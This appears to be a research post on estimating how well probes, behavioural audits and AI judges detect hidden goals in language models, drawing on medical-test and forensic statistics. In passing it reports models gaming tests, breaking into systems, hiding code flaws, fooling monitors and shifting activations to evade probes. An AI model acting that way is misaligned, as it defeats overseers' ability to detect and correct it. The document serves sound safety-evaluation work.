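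Another option is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests. Doctors often diagnose pneumococcal pneumonia this way, using cultures of blood and sputum among other tests, according to *Addressing the need for economic modelling*. How accurate a new test appears depends heavily on the rule for combining the reference tests. Suppose there are two independent tests, each as accurate as the reference above. If one positive result is enough, the composite catches 96% of cases but also flags 19% of healthy people, and a perfect new test would appear only 36% sensitive. If both must be positive, it would appear 88% sensitive. A developer who counts a model as misaligned whenever a red team, a probe or an AI judge flags it is using the first rule, which distorts the estimate more. The distortion grows when the condition is rarer than the 10% assumed here, as hidden goals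 probably are.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against saving money by running a third test only where the first two disagree, because this gives biased estimates. If the first two tests make the same mistake, they agree, so the third test never checks it.

### Two tests and two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two tests without assuming that either is always correct. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. Statisticians call this a latent class method because each person belongs to a class, ill or healthy, that nobody observes directly.

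Let *p* be the share of a population that is ill, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the sensitivities of the tests, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ their false positive rates. If the tests err independently, the four possible results should occur at these rates:

| Result | Expected share of the population |
|---|---|
| Both positive | *p*·*S*₁·*S*₂ + (1 − *p*)·*F*₁·*F*₂ |
| Only test 1 positive | *p*·*S*₁·(1 − *S*₂) + (1 − *p*)·*F*₁·(1 − *F*₂) |
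| Only test 2 positive | *p*·(1 − *S*₁)·*S*₂ + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *F*₁)·*F*₂ |
| Both negative | *p*·(1 − *S*₁)·(1 − *S*₂) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *F*₁)·(1 − *F*₂) |

The four counts must add up to the number of people tested, so each population provides three independent counts. Three counts from one population aren't enough to solve for five unknowns. If the tests are equally accurate in a second population, adding it provides three more counts but only one more unknown, its own value of *p*. Researchers can then use the six counts to solve for the six unknowns. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in which group is labeled ill and which healthy, and researchers keep the one in which the tests do better than chance.

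Hui and Walter applied this to the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district and a sanatorium.

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

"Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests" estimated that 2.7% of people in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

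The agreement is impressive but only weakly tests the assumptions. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, yet both of their tests look for a hardened swelling on the arm. The assumption of equal accuracy is also largely unchecked. By their estimates, about 948 people with tuberculosis were in the sanatorium and only about 15 in the school district, so the sensitivity estimates come almost entirely from the sanatorium. The 362 confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study. If the tests had missed many mild cases in the school district, the sensitivity estimates would hardly have changed.

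The data also can't show when the assumptions fail, because estimating the six unknowns uses all six counts and leaves none to test the assumptions. Suppose the developer in the running example applies its probe and a second tool to two families of models, and half of all hidden goals are invisible to both tools. The tools flag models with invisible goals no more often than ordinary models, so the method counts them as ordinary. It estimates the probe's sensitivity at 75%, which is correct for the visible goals, but the true figure for all hidden goals is 42.5%. Testing more models would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. At the true sensitivity, a clean result from the probe would leave a 3.3% probability of a hidden goal, not 1.4%.

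### Models that allow for shared errors

With more than two tests, researchers can relax the assumption that the tests err independently. One approach gives each patient a hidden score for how easy the disease is to detect, which raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on several tests at once. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tried this on simulated patients who took four related blood tests and a culture test. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients but the model assumed independence, its 95% interval for the culture test's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. With the right kind of dependence in the model, the interval contained the true value 97% of the time. Treating the culture test as perfect was worse than wrongly assuming independence,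 and made the estimated specificities of the blood tests 10 to 20 percentage points too low.

With real patients, nobody knows which kind of dependence between test errors is right. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed tests on 320 people in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated the sensitivity of culture at 61% if errors were independent, 74% if the blood tests shared errors among uninfected people, and 67% if they shared errors among both groups. The last model fitted best. But researchers cannot include every kind of dependence in a model and estimate them all from the data. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a case with three test results per patient, which gives only seven independent counts for estimating 13 unknowns, so the rest of the information has to come from outside knowledge.

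### Easy cases and unchecked negatives

Even with a good reference, the choice of cases can distort the result. Spectrum bias arises when researchers test on obvious cases and then apply the accuracy figures to subtle ones. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with COVID antibody tests on 856 people from the general population. When the researchers removed 241 people with borderline antibody levels, one test's sensitivity rose by nearly 10 percentage points from 85%, and another's reached 100%. The figures then closely matched the manufacturers' published ones.

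The equivalent in model auditing is to keep only the clearest cases. In one *Telling FIBS* experiment, an AI judge scored answers to politically sensitive questions from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers above 90 or below 10. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Discarding the answers in between makes the labels more reliable, but the AUROC is then weak evidence of how well the probes detect half-truths.

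Verification bias arises when researchers follow up positive results more often than negative ones. Doctors usually send patients for an X-ray of the heart's arteries if their exercise stress test is abnormal, but usually don't if it is normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease had this bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% (50 of 55). If cancer is equally common in patients with the same scan result whether or not they had a biopsy, about 67 patients with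 abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the sensitivity is only 57%. The corrected figure depends heavily on the 5 cancers found in patients with normal scans. If the biopsies had found 2 instead, it would be 77%.

A developer that investigates flagged models and deploys the rest will have the same bias. It can correct this by investigating a random sample of models with clean results just as thoroughly, but the sample must be large. Among the 2,000 hypothetical models used earlier to illustrate base rates, 1,735 had a clean result, and 25 of these had a hidden goal. Even if the developer investigated a random 100 of the 1,735 perfectly, it would have almost a one-in-four chance of finding none of the 25. Verification can also be selective because another monitor determines which cases are included. In its hidden-goal experiment, *Telling FIBS* kept only lies that a monitor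 of the model's written reasoning had flagged, so it didn't test the probes on lies that the monitor had missed.

### How far the medical methods carry over

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapted the Hui-Walter method to machine-learning classifiers. When they had only one population, they split it statistically into two. They warn that the equations sometimes have no usable solution. Families of models could serve as the populations in tests for hidden goals, but there are few families and many are related. The developer also has only 54 models. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, written to plan a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculates that it would take about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

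The families must also differ in how common hidden goals are, and the obvious way to ensure this is to plant some. The sensitivity estimate would then come almost entirely from the planted models, just as Hui and Walter's came from the sanatorium, and the developer would still not know how well the probe detects goals that arose by accident. Using transcripts instead of models would provide far more data, but it would estimate how often the probe misjudges transcripts rather than models.

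Adding AI judges as extra tests may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine made such similar errors that it was worth about two independent votes.

Defining the trait is a deeper problem. A latent class is only the grouping that best explains the test results, whereas tuberculosis exists whether or not anyone tests for it. If a probe and an activation oracle both react to recent fine-tuning, the method could estimate their sensitivity to fine-tuning, and the developer could mistake this for their sensitivity to hidden goals. Smith and colleagues add that several descriptions of a model's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

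A safety case should therefore not quote a Hui-Walter estimate of sensitivity to hidden goals. The methods are more promising for narrow traits that appear in many transcripts, such as false reports of test results. Even for those traits, checking a random sample by hand is usually better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the validity of corrections based on such a sample comes from how researchers drew it, whereas a latent class model depends on assumptions about the errors.

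### What a developer can still claim

The developer can replace each error rate with a range. Suppose it can argue that at most 4 of its 24 planted-behaviour models have only a reflex, and that at most 2 of its 30 ordinary models have a hidden goal nobody planted. The developer then leaves out the reflex models and counts the models with unplanted goals among those that have hidden goals. In the worst case, the probe flagged all four reflex models and missed both unplanted goals, so its sensitivity is 14 of 22, or 64%. In the best case it is 20 of 22, or 91%. The false positive rate is between 4% and 11%. With the 5% prior, a flag raises the probability of a hidden goal to between 24% and 57%, and a clean result lowers it to between 0.5% and 2.1%. Allowing for sampling error would widen these ranges. A reviewer can see which assumptions matter and ask the developer to justify them, including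 the limit of four reflex models.

Comparing tools requires less information. Suppose the developer runs the probe and an activation oracle on the same models and investigates every flag from either. It confirms 12 hidden goals among the probe's flags and 8 among the oracle's. The total number of hidden goals is unknown because both tools may have missed some, but it is the same for both, so the probe's detection rate on these models is one and a half times the oracle's. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers medical studies of this type, in which doctors apply two tests and check only the positive results. The comparison is unfair if the investigators' methods resemble one of the tools, and with so few cases the order could be due to chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the set of ranks each candidate might hold instead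 of a single order.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, in which some players conceal their role. Each should win about half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is providing useful information. The researchers would have to try several games, because a detector might learn to recognise the werewolf's role rather than the lies. They would also have to show that the detector provides information beyond what the opponent's written reasoning reveals, since current models may need such reasoning to lie well. A higher win rate would be a reason to try the detector as an alarm, but the developer still wouldn't know what share of hidden goals it misses.

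## Turn a result into a weight

A reviewer with even rough error rates for the probe can calculate each result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model has a hidden goal divided by its probability if the model doesn't. A result with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. In the running example, a flag has a ratio of 7.5 (75% divided by 10%) and a clean result has a ratio of 0.28 (25% divided by 90%).

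The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by 7.5, which gives 0.39, and dividing 0.39 by 1.39 converts that back to a probability of 28%. The same steps give 1.4% for a clean result. Using odds separates what the probe contributed from what the reviewers believed beforehand, so reviewers who disagree about the prior can still agree on the 7.5.

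The ratio is also the part a trial can measure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, points out that it is often easier to estimate the probability of an observation given a claim than the probability of the claim given the observation. The developer can count how many planted-behaviour models the probe flags, but cannot count how many flagged real models have hidden goals.

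A measured ratio is only as precise as the trial that produced it. At the ends of the intervals from the 54 models, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 for a flag and from 0.10 to 0.64 for a clean result.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value* calculates the effect for the fingerprint examiners in the large study by Ulery and colleagues. At the threshold the examiners used, a declared match had a ratio of about 500. With a lower threshold, they would have declared a match for 88% of pairs from the same finger and 2.2% of pairs from different fingers, and the ratio would have dropped to about 39. A developer who lowers the probe's threshold to catch more hidden goals also makes each flag weaker evidence.

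### Allow for the chance that the probe fails on this model

These calculations assume that the trial's error rates hold for the new model. Transfer doubt is the probability that they don't, and published results give good reason for some doubt. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools could read the same quirk easily or hardly at all, depending on how the researchers had trained it into the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of prompt used to build a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and conversations of many turns, both of which are common with coding agents.

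Suppose the reviewers think there is a 30% chance that the probe cannot detect hidden goals in the new model, in which case it would flag the model 10% of the time whether or not the model had one. The chance of a flag if the model has a hidden goal is then 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 10%, or 55.5%. The false positive rate is still 10%. The ratio for a flag falls from 7.5 to 5.55, so a flag raises the probability of a hidden goal to 23% instead of 28%. The ratio for a clean result rises from 0.28 to 0.49, so a clean result lowers the probability to 2.5% instead of 1.4%.

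Transfer doubt weakened the clean result much more than it weakened the flag. It reduced the sensitivity by about a quarter but raised the miss rate, on which the strength of a clean result depends, from 25% to 44.5%. The better the probe did in the trial, the larger this effect. If its sensitivity had been 99%, a clean result would leave a probability of 0.06% without transfer doubt and 1.6% with it.

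If the probe fails in this way, the ratio for a clean result can never be lower than the transfer doubt, here 0.3, even if the probe caught every hidden goal in the trial. For a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to below 1%, the transfer doubt would have to be under 0.19. To lower it to below 0.1%, the transfer doubt would have to be under 0.019. A larger trial on the same kinds of model would not reduce the transfer doubt.

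The limits in a real safety case could be much stricter. In the worked example by Barrett and colleagues, the probability of harm from an AI agent's scheming must be less than 1 in 40,000. This isn't directly comparable with the 2.5%, because a hidden goal need not lead to harm. But for a clean result alone to lower the probability from 5% to 1 in 40,000, transfer doubt would have to be below about 1 in 2,000. I know of no tool for which anyone could justify that, so most of the reduction would have to come from the rest of the case.

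The weight of a clean result depends on how likely the probe is to fail on this model if the model has a hidden goal. That chance may be higher than the probe's failure rate on models in general, because a goal that has survived training and testing unnoticed is probably hard to detect. If the reviewers put it at 60%, a clean result leaves 3.6%. To inform their estimate, they can plant goals by several methods and count the methods for which the probe does no better than chance. Three out of ten would suggest 30%, although a goal that arose by accident might not resemble any of the planted ones.

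A probe can also fail by flagging far too often. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but for a linear probe on one of the models, it also cut the average detection rate across types of attack from 95% to 71%.

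If the reviewers' 30% doubt is about this kind of failure, the flag suffers more. Suppose that a failed probe would flag the new model 75% of the time whether or not it had a hidden goal:

| Assumption about the new model | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's error rates hold | 28% | 1.4% |
| 30% chance that the probe flags 10% of the time regardless | 23% | 2.5% |
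| 30% chance that the probe flags 75% of the time regardless | 12% | 1.8% |

The developer can check whether the probe flags too often by running it on many harmless variants of the new model. Checking whether it misses hidden goals is harder, because the developer would need a version of the model with a real hidden goal and can only create one with a planted goal. A developer who gets an unwelcome flag will also be tempted to dismiss the probe as oversensitive. Before running the probe, the developer should therefore record how likely it thinks false alarms and missed goals are.

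### False positives limit what a flag is worth

DNA evidence shows how ordinary errors can limit the weight of an impressive result. A laboratory may report that only one unrelated person in a billion would share the DNA profile from a crime scene. That figure accounts for coincidental matches but not for mistakes such as swapped samples, as the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes acknowledges in a footnote to its guideline on reporting evidence (ENFSI (2015)).

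Let *r* be the probability of a coincidental match and *e* the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports a match between different profiles. If the laboratory always reports true matches, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is 1 / (*r* + *e*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is one in a billion and *e* is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000, and lowering *r* to one in a trillion would barely change it. For a suspect with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, perhaps somebody the police found only by searching a database, a reported match brings the odds to about even, whereas it would bring them to a million to one if the laboratory made no errors.

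The same limit applies to a striking interpretability result. Suppose the developer calculates that random noise would give an ordinary model a score as high as the new model's one time in a million. But if bugs, mislabelled model files or unusual but harmless fine-tuning produce such scores in one ordinary model out of 50, the flag's weight is at most 50.

A reviewer can check a claimed ratio with Turing's rule, which SWGDAM (2025), a working group of forensic DNA scientists in the US and Canada, suggests as context for DNA results. If the trait is absent, a result with a ratio of *x* or more should occur at most one time in *x*. So if a developer claims a ratio of 100 for a flag, the probe should flag no more than 1% of ordinary models. In the trial, it flagged 3 out of 30, or 10%.

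### Say what the ratio compares

A likelihood ratio compares two propositions, and changing either one can change the ratio. ENFSI tells examiners to set both before they see the findings and, if there is no alternative to compare, to say that they cannot assess the value of the findings. It also warns against choosing an alternative because it makes the ratio large, as "He has nothing to do with it" can.

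"The model is ordinary" may be just as convenient an alternative in a safety case. Suppose the new model has had a lot of harmless fine-tuning, and the probe flags 30% of harmless models with similar fine-tuning. Compared with those models, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 and raises a 5% prior to 12%. The developer should use the alternative that best describes what the new model would be like if it had no hidden goal, even if fewer test models match that description.

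Forensic scientists often translate ratios into words, but their scales differ. In the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, the lowest band runs from about 1 to 3 and covers findings that do not help to decide between the propositions. Medicine has a separate rule of thumb, which *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies to tests for a plant disease. The table inverts the ratio for a clean result so that it can be compared on these scales, and 0.28 becomes 3.6 in favour of no hidden goal.

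| Scale | Flag (7.5) | Clean result (3.6) | Clean result with 30% chance of blindness (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFSI | Weak support | Weak support | Weak support |
| Forensic Science Regulator | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable | Does not assist |
| SWGDAM | Limited support | Limited support | Limited support |
| Medical rule of thumb | Moderate shift | Small shift | Small shift |

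A safety case that calls the flag "moderate" evidence could therefore mean what ENFSI would call weak. Words can also mislead through what SWGDAM describes as the "weak evidence effect", in which people take weak evidence for one proposition as strong evidence for the other. A board that reads "weak evidence of a hidden goal" might feel reassured by a result that raised the probability from 5% to 28%. SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited" partly for this reason, and says that examiners should never give the words without the number. The Forensic Science Regulator adds that nobody should work back from the words to a number.

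Even without numbers, reviewers can give a result one weight for a claim about the test and another for a claim about deployment. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. They declined to publish likelihood ratios, partly because they thought the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results transferred.

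When there are numbers, the developer should give the range as well as the best estimate. LRCFS's *Communicating uncertainty* suggests wording such as "between 10 to 100 times more support". For the probe, the developer could write that a flag is about 7.5 times more likely if the model has a hidden goal than if it is ordinary, with a plausible range of 2 to 43. According to SWGDAM, a DNA laboratory that reports only one value should generally choose the lowest. This protects defendants. A safety case has to protect the people the model could harm, so the cautious value is the highest plausible ratio for a flag and the plausible ratio closest to 1 for a clean result.

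### The prosecutor's fallacy and the choice of prior

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. In the running example, a flagged model has a 28% chance of having a hidden goal, given a 5% prior. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the chance at 90%, because the probe flags only 10% of ordinary models. The mistake is just as easy to make in science. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which the same positive result has a 26% chance of being false if the hypothesis had a 50% prior, and a 76% chance if the prior was 10%.

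Forensic examiners avoid the fallacy by reporting only the likelihood ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator leaves the broader judgement to the court because that judgement depends on all the evidence. It also wants examiners not to be told irrelevant information, such as a suspect's previous convictions. Doctors do need a prior, but they can often look one up. For example, *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, puts the prevalence of a common form of glaucoma at about 2.5% among people over 40 in south India.

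A developer writing its own safety case has no prevalence to start from and no court to make the final judgment. It sets the prior, the ratio and the transfer doubt itself, and it usually wants to deploy the model. If it lowers the prior from 5% to 1% after a flag, the probability drops from 28% to 7%, and an outsider may find it hard to show that the change was wrong.

The best remedy is for the developer to report the ratio and the evidence about transfer, and for the board or regulator making the decision to choose the prior and record it before anyone runs the probe. The record should also list the evidence behind the prior, so that nobody counts the same behavioural tests twice. If the result is already known, ENFSI advises having another examiner who hasn't seen it make the assessment. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case similarly recommend that reviewers form their own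 views before reading the developer's.

The prior should reflect how probable a hidden goal is, however bad the consequences would be. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, rejects the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. The consequences should affect the limit for deployment instead. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* illustrates this with a trait that a criminal shares with many other people. If 100 people have the trait, each has a 1% chance of being guilty, far too low to convict anyone. But if the trait were a positive test for a deadly infectious disease, a 1% chance of carrying it could easily justify quarantine.

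### Report the result for a range of priors

Since people will disagree about the prior, the developer should show what the result implies under several different priors. The figures below account for the 30% chance that the probe cannot detect hidden goals in the new model.

| Prior | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
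| 5% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 11% |
| 50% | 85% | 33% |

The developer can also work backwards from the decision. If the company will deploy only when the probability is below 1%, a clean result is enough for anyone with a prior below about 2%, but those already below 1% would have deployed without the probe. A clean result therefore changes the decision only for priors between 1% and about 2%, and a flag changes it only for priors between about 0.2% and 1%. At the unfavourable ends of the trial's intervals, the range for a clean result shrinks to between 1% and 1.3%. The reviewers in the running example, whose prior is 5%, would refuse to deploy on this evidence whatever the probe reported.

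## Combine it with behavioural tests and red-teaming

The reviewers in the running example would not deploy on the probe's evidence alone, so the developer also runs a behavioural audit. An AI agent and a human red team test the model in a wide range of scenarios, and they find nothing either. The combined weight of the two clean results depends on whether the audit and the probe tend to miss the same models.

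### Why look inside the model at all

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI) points out that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. But the goal must affect the model's computations, and a model probably has less control over its activations than over its answers. Some researchers conclude that interpretability provides the only evidence a model cannot fake by behaving well.

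Neel Nanda, who worked on the paper by Smith and colleagues about labelling deception, used to accept this argument but no longer does. He thinks it holds interpretability to a laxer standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools capture only part of what a model computes, nobody has the true answer to check them against, and it is unclear how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule out deception. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Nanda still wants developers to use the tools as one imperfect layer among several, because even a tool that misses a lot is useful if it can catch things the other layers miss.

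Some evidence already supports his last worry. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Chris Cundy of FAR.AI and his colleagues studied the effects of penalising a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. Harsher penalties mostly taught the model to justify its cheating or to shift the activations that the probe reads. At some settings, though, the penalty made the model work honestly where it would otherwise have cheated. So a model's internals are hard to fake only if training hasn't rewarded the model for fooling the tool.

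Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even if a deception probe fires very suspiciously, the people in charge probably won't take drastic action until somebody shows them recognisably bad behaviour. This matters more when a probe flags a problem than when it finds none, and it is a reason to plan behavioural follow-up tests before running the probe.

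Nanda's position fits the published results better and sets a more achievable aim for the safety case. The probe has to catch some of the models that the audit misses, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than the audit.

### Behavioural searches also have unknown miss rates

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

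Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the search's miss rate. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may be easier to find than any still unknown.

Audits of whole models have the same problem. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic describes four exercises in which it tested its auditing methods on models with deliberately planted behaviours. The audits succeeded in the first three. In one of these, an automated audit found 7 of 10 quirks that researchers had given a model through its standing instructions. In the fourth exercise, the model had learned to wait until it had been through several sessions with the same memory file before putting flaws into code. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring, a second method, detected it.

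The audit in the running example is about that good, missing 30% of models with a hidden goal and passing 95% of those without one. The probe's corresponding rates are still 25% and 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below leave out transfer doubt until it affects the result.

### Why the miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

The share of models with a hidden goal that get past both methods is 7.5% (30% × 25%) only if the probe catches the models that the audit missed as often as it catches the rest.

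In 1999 the same mistake helped convict Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the court that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he multiplied this by itself to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society objected in 2001 that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death in the same family much more likely. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, for example, the chance of two would be 1 in 7.3 million. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

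Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence by experiment. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and use the majority's output, in the hope that the programs will rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs written by students at two universities, each working alone from the same specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

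Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They conclude that using several programs may help less than it would if the programs failed independently,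 not that it is pointless.

Hidden goals probably vary in how hard they are to detect too, and this alone would make two very different methods tend to miss the same ones. In the earlier split of the 24 planted goals by difficulty, the probe caught 8 of 8 easy ones, 6 of 8 moderately hard ones and 4 of 8 hard ones. Suppose the audit catches 8, 5 and 4. Even if the two methods err independently within each level of difficulty, about 11% of the models will get past both, compared with the 7% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

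### What the overlap does to the running example

If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, the share of models with a hidden goal that both methods miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 7.5% + 0.5 × 19.8%, or about 17%. The largest possible overlap is 25%, if the audit misses every model that the probe misses. Throughout the table, the two methods' errors on models without a hidden goal are assumed to be independent, so 85.5% of those models pass both (95% × 90%).

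| Evidence | Share of models with a hidden goal that it misses | Probability of a hidden goal after clean results (5% prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 30% | 1.6% |
| Audit and probe, independent misses | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Audit and probe, correlation 0.5 | 17% | 1.1% |
| Audit and probe, full overlap | 25% | 1.5% |

So the probe might cut the remaining probability by more than two-thirds or barely change it. If the company will deploy only when the probability is below 1%, its decision depends on whether the correlation is below about 0.45.

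The developer can try to measure the overlap by running both methods on its planted-behaviour models and counting how many of the audit's misses the probe catches. With 24 models, the audit will miss about seven. For the developer to show with 95% confidence that the overlap is small enough for the 1% limit, the probe would have to catch at least six of those seven. It would catch that many less than half the time, even if its errors were independent of the audit's.

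Adding a method also adds false alarms. The audit alone flags 5% of models without a hidden goal, but counting a flag from either method raises this to 14.5%.

### What makes the errors overlap

The developer may have tuned the audit and the probe on the same planted-behaviour models. Both will then be good at finding goals planted in those particular ways, but a goal that arose by accident could escape both. Testing on the same models would therefore understate how much the two methods' misses overlap. It is better to tune each method on a different family of models and measure the overlap on a third family, with goals planted in other ways.

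An audit and a probe can also fail together if the same AI judge scores the audit and interprets the probe's output, because one persuasive explanation could mislead the judge on both. Anthropic found that a new type of monitor would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, because the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that the environment was simulated. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a program that worked only for the single test it had seen, and added a dubious justification. A weak AI monitor accepted the program even though the researchers had warned it to look for this trick.

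Anthropic used Claude models to grade other Claude models when it assessed Mythos Preview, and acknowledges that the models could in theory collude. As a check, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, word searches and other methods that didn't rely on the graders' scores. These transcripts are the most valuable part of the check, because transcripts chosen by a grader's scores are unlikely to include what the grader missed.

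The two methods can also share a threat model. If nobody on the team has thought of a way a model could go wrong, the audit will have no scenario for it and the probe will have no examples of it, so reading activations during the audit can't make up for the missing scenario. Anthropic admits that before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope.

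Training can affect behaviour and activations together, even if nobody trains the model against a probe. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports Cundy's finding that learning to cheat can change a model's belief about whether cheating is honest. The model's explanations would then sound sincere, and a probe for dishonesty might detect nothing.

To find such links, the developer can list what each method assumes. Anthropic did something close to this when it investigated Mythos 5. Its researchers read the model's written reasoning and asked it follow-up questions. Both methods depend on the model correctly identifying why it acted and reporting that honestly. The researchers also edited transcripts to see whether the model would act differently, and used two interpretability tools. These methods don't rely on the model's account of itself. Agreement between the written reasoning and the follow-up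 answers therefore adds less evidence than agreement between the written reasoning and the results of a transcript edit.

But AI graders classified the written reasoning, the follow-up answers and the results of the edited transcripts, so those three methods shared a possible source of error. The two interpretability tools also shared a possible source of error, because both read activations from the same model. One describes activations in a paragraph of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence, though it found the results only weakly suggestive in this case. It trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

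### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is one possible reason for an audit and a probe to fail together, and researchers can test it directly. If a model suspects that it is being tested and sets its goal aside, the audit will record good behaviour, and a probe applied to the same session may find no active goal. Such suspicion appears to be common in recent models, based on published rates.

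The developer repeats the audit while using a steering vector to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, and runs the probe on the new sessions. If misbehaviour and flags both become more common, the model's awareness of being tested had probably caused both methods to miss the same problem. If neither changes, either the awareness had no such effect or the steering failed to remove the awareness.

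To tell these apart, the developer needs a planted-behaviour model that misbehaves only when it does not detect a test. Steering should bring out the misbehaviour. The developer should also steer ordinary models, because changing a model's activations can cause odd behaviour or push a probe's score over the threshold.

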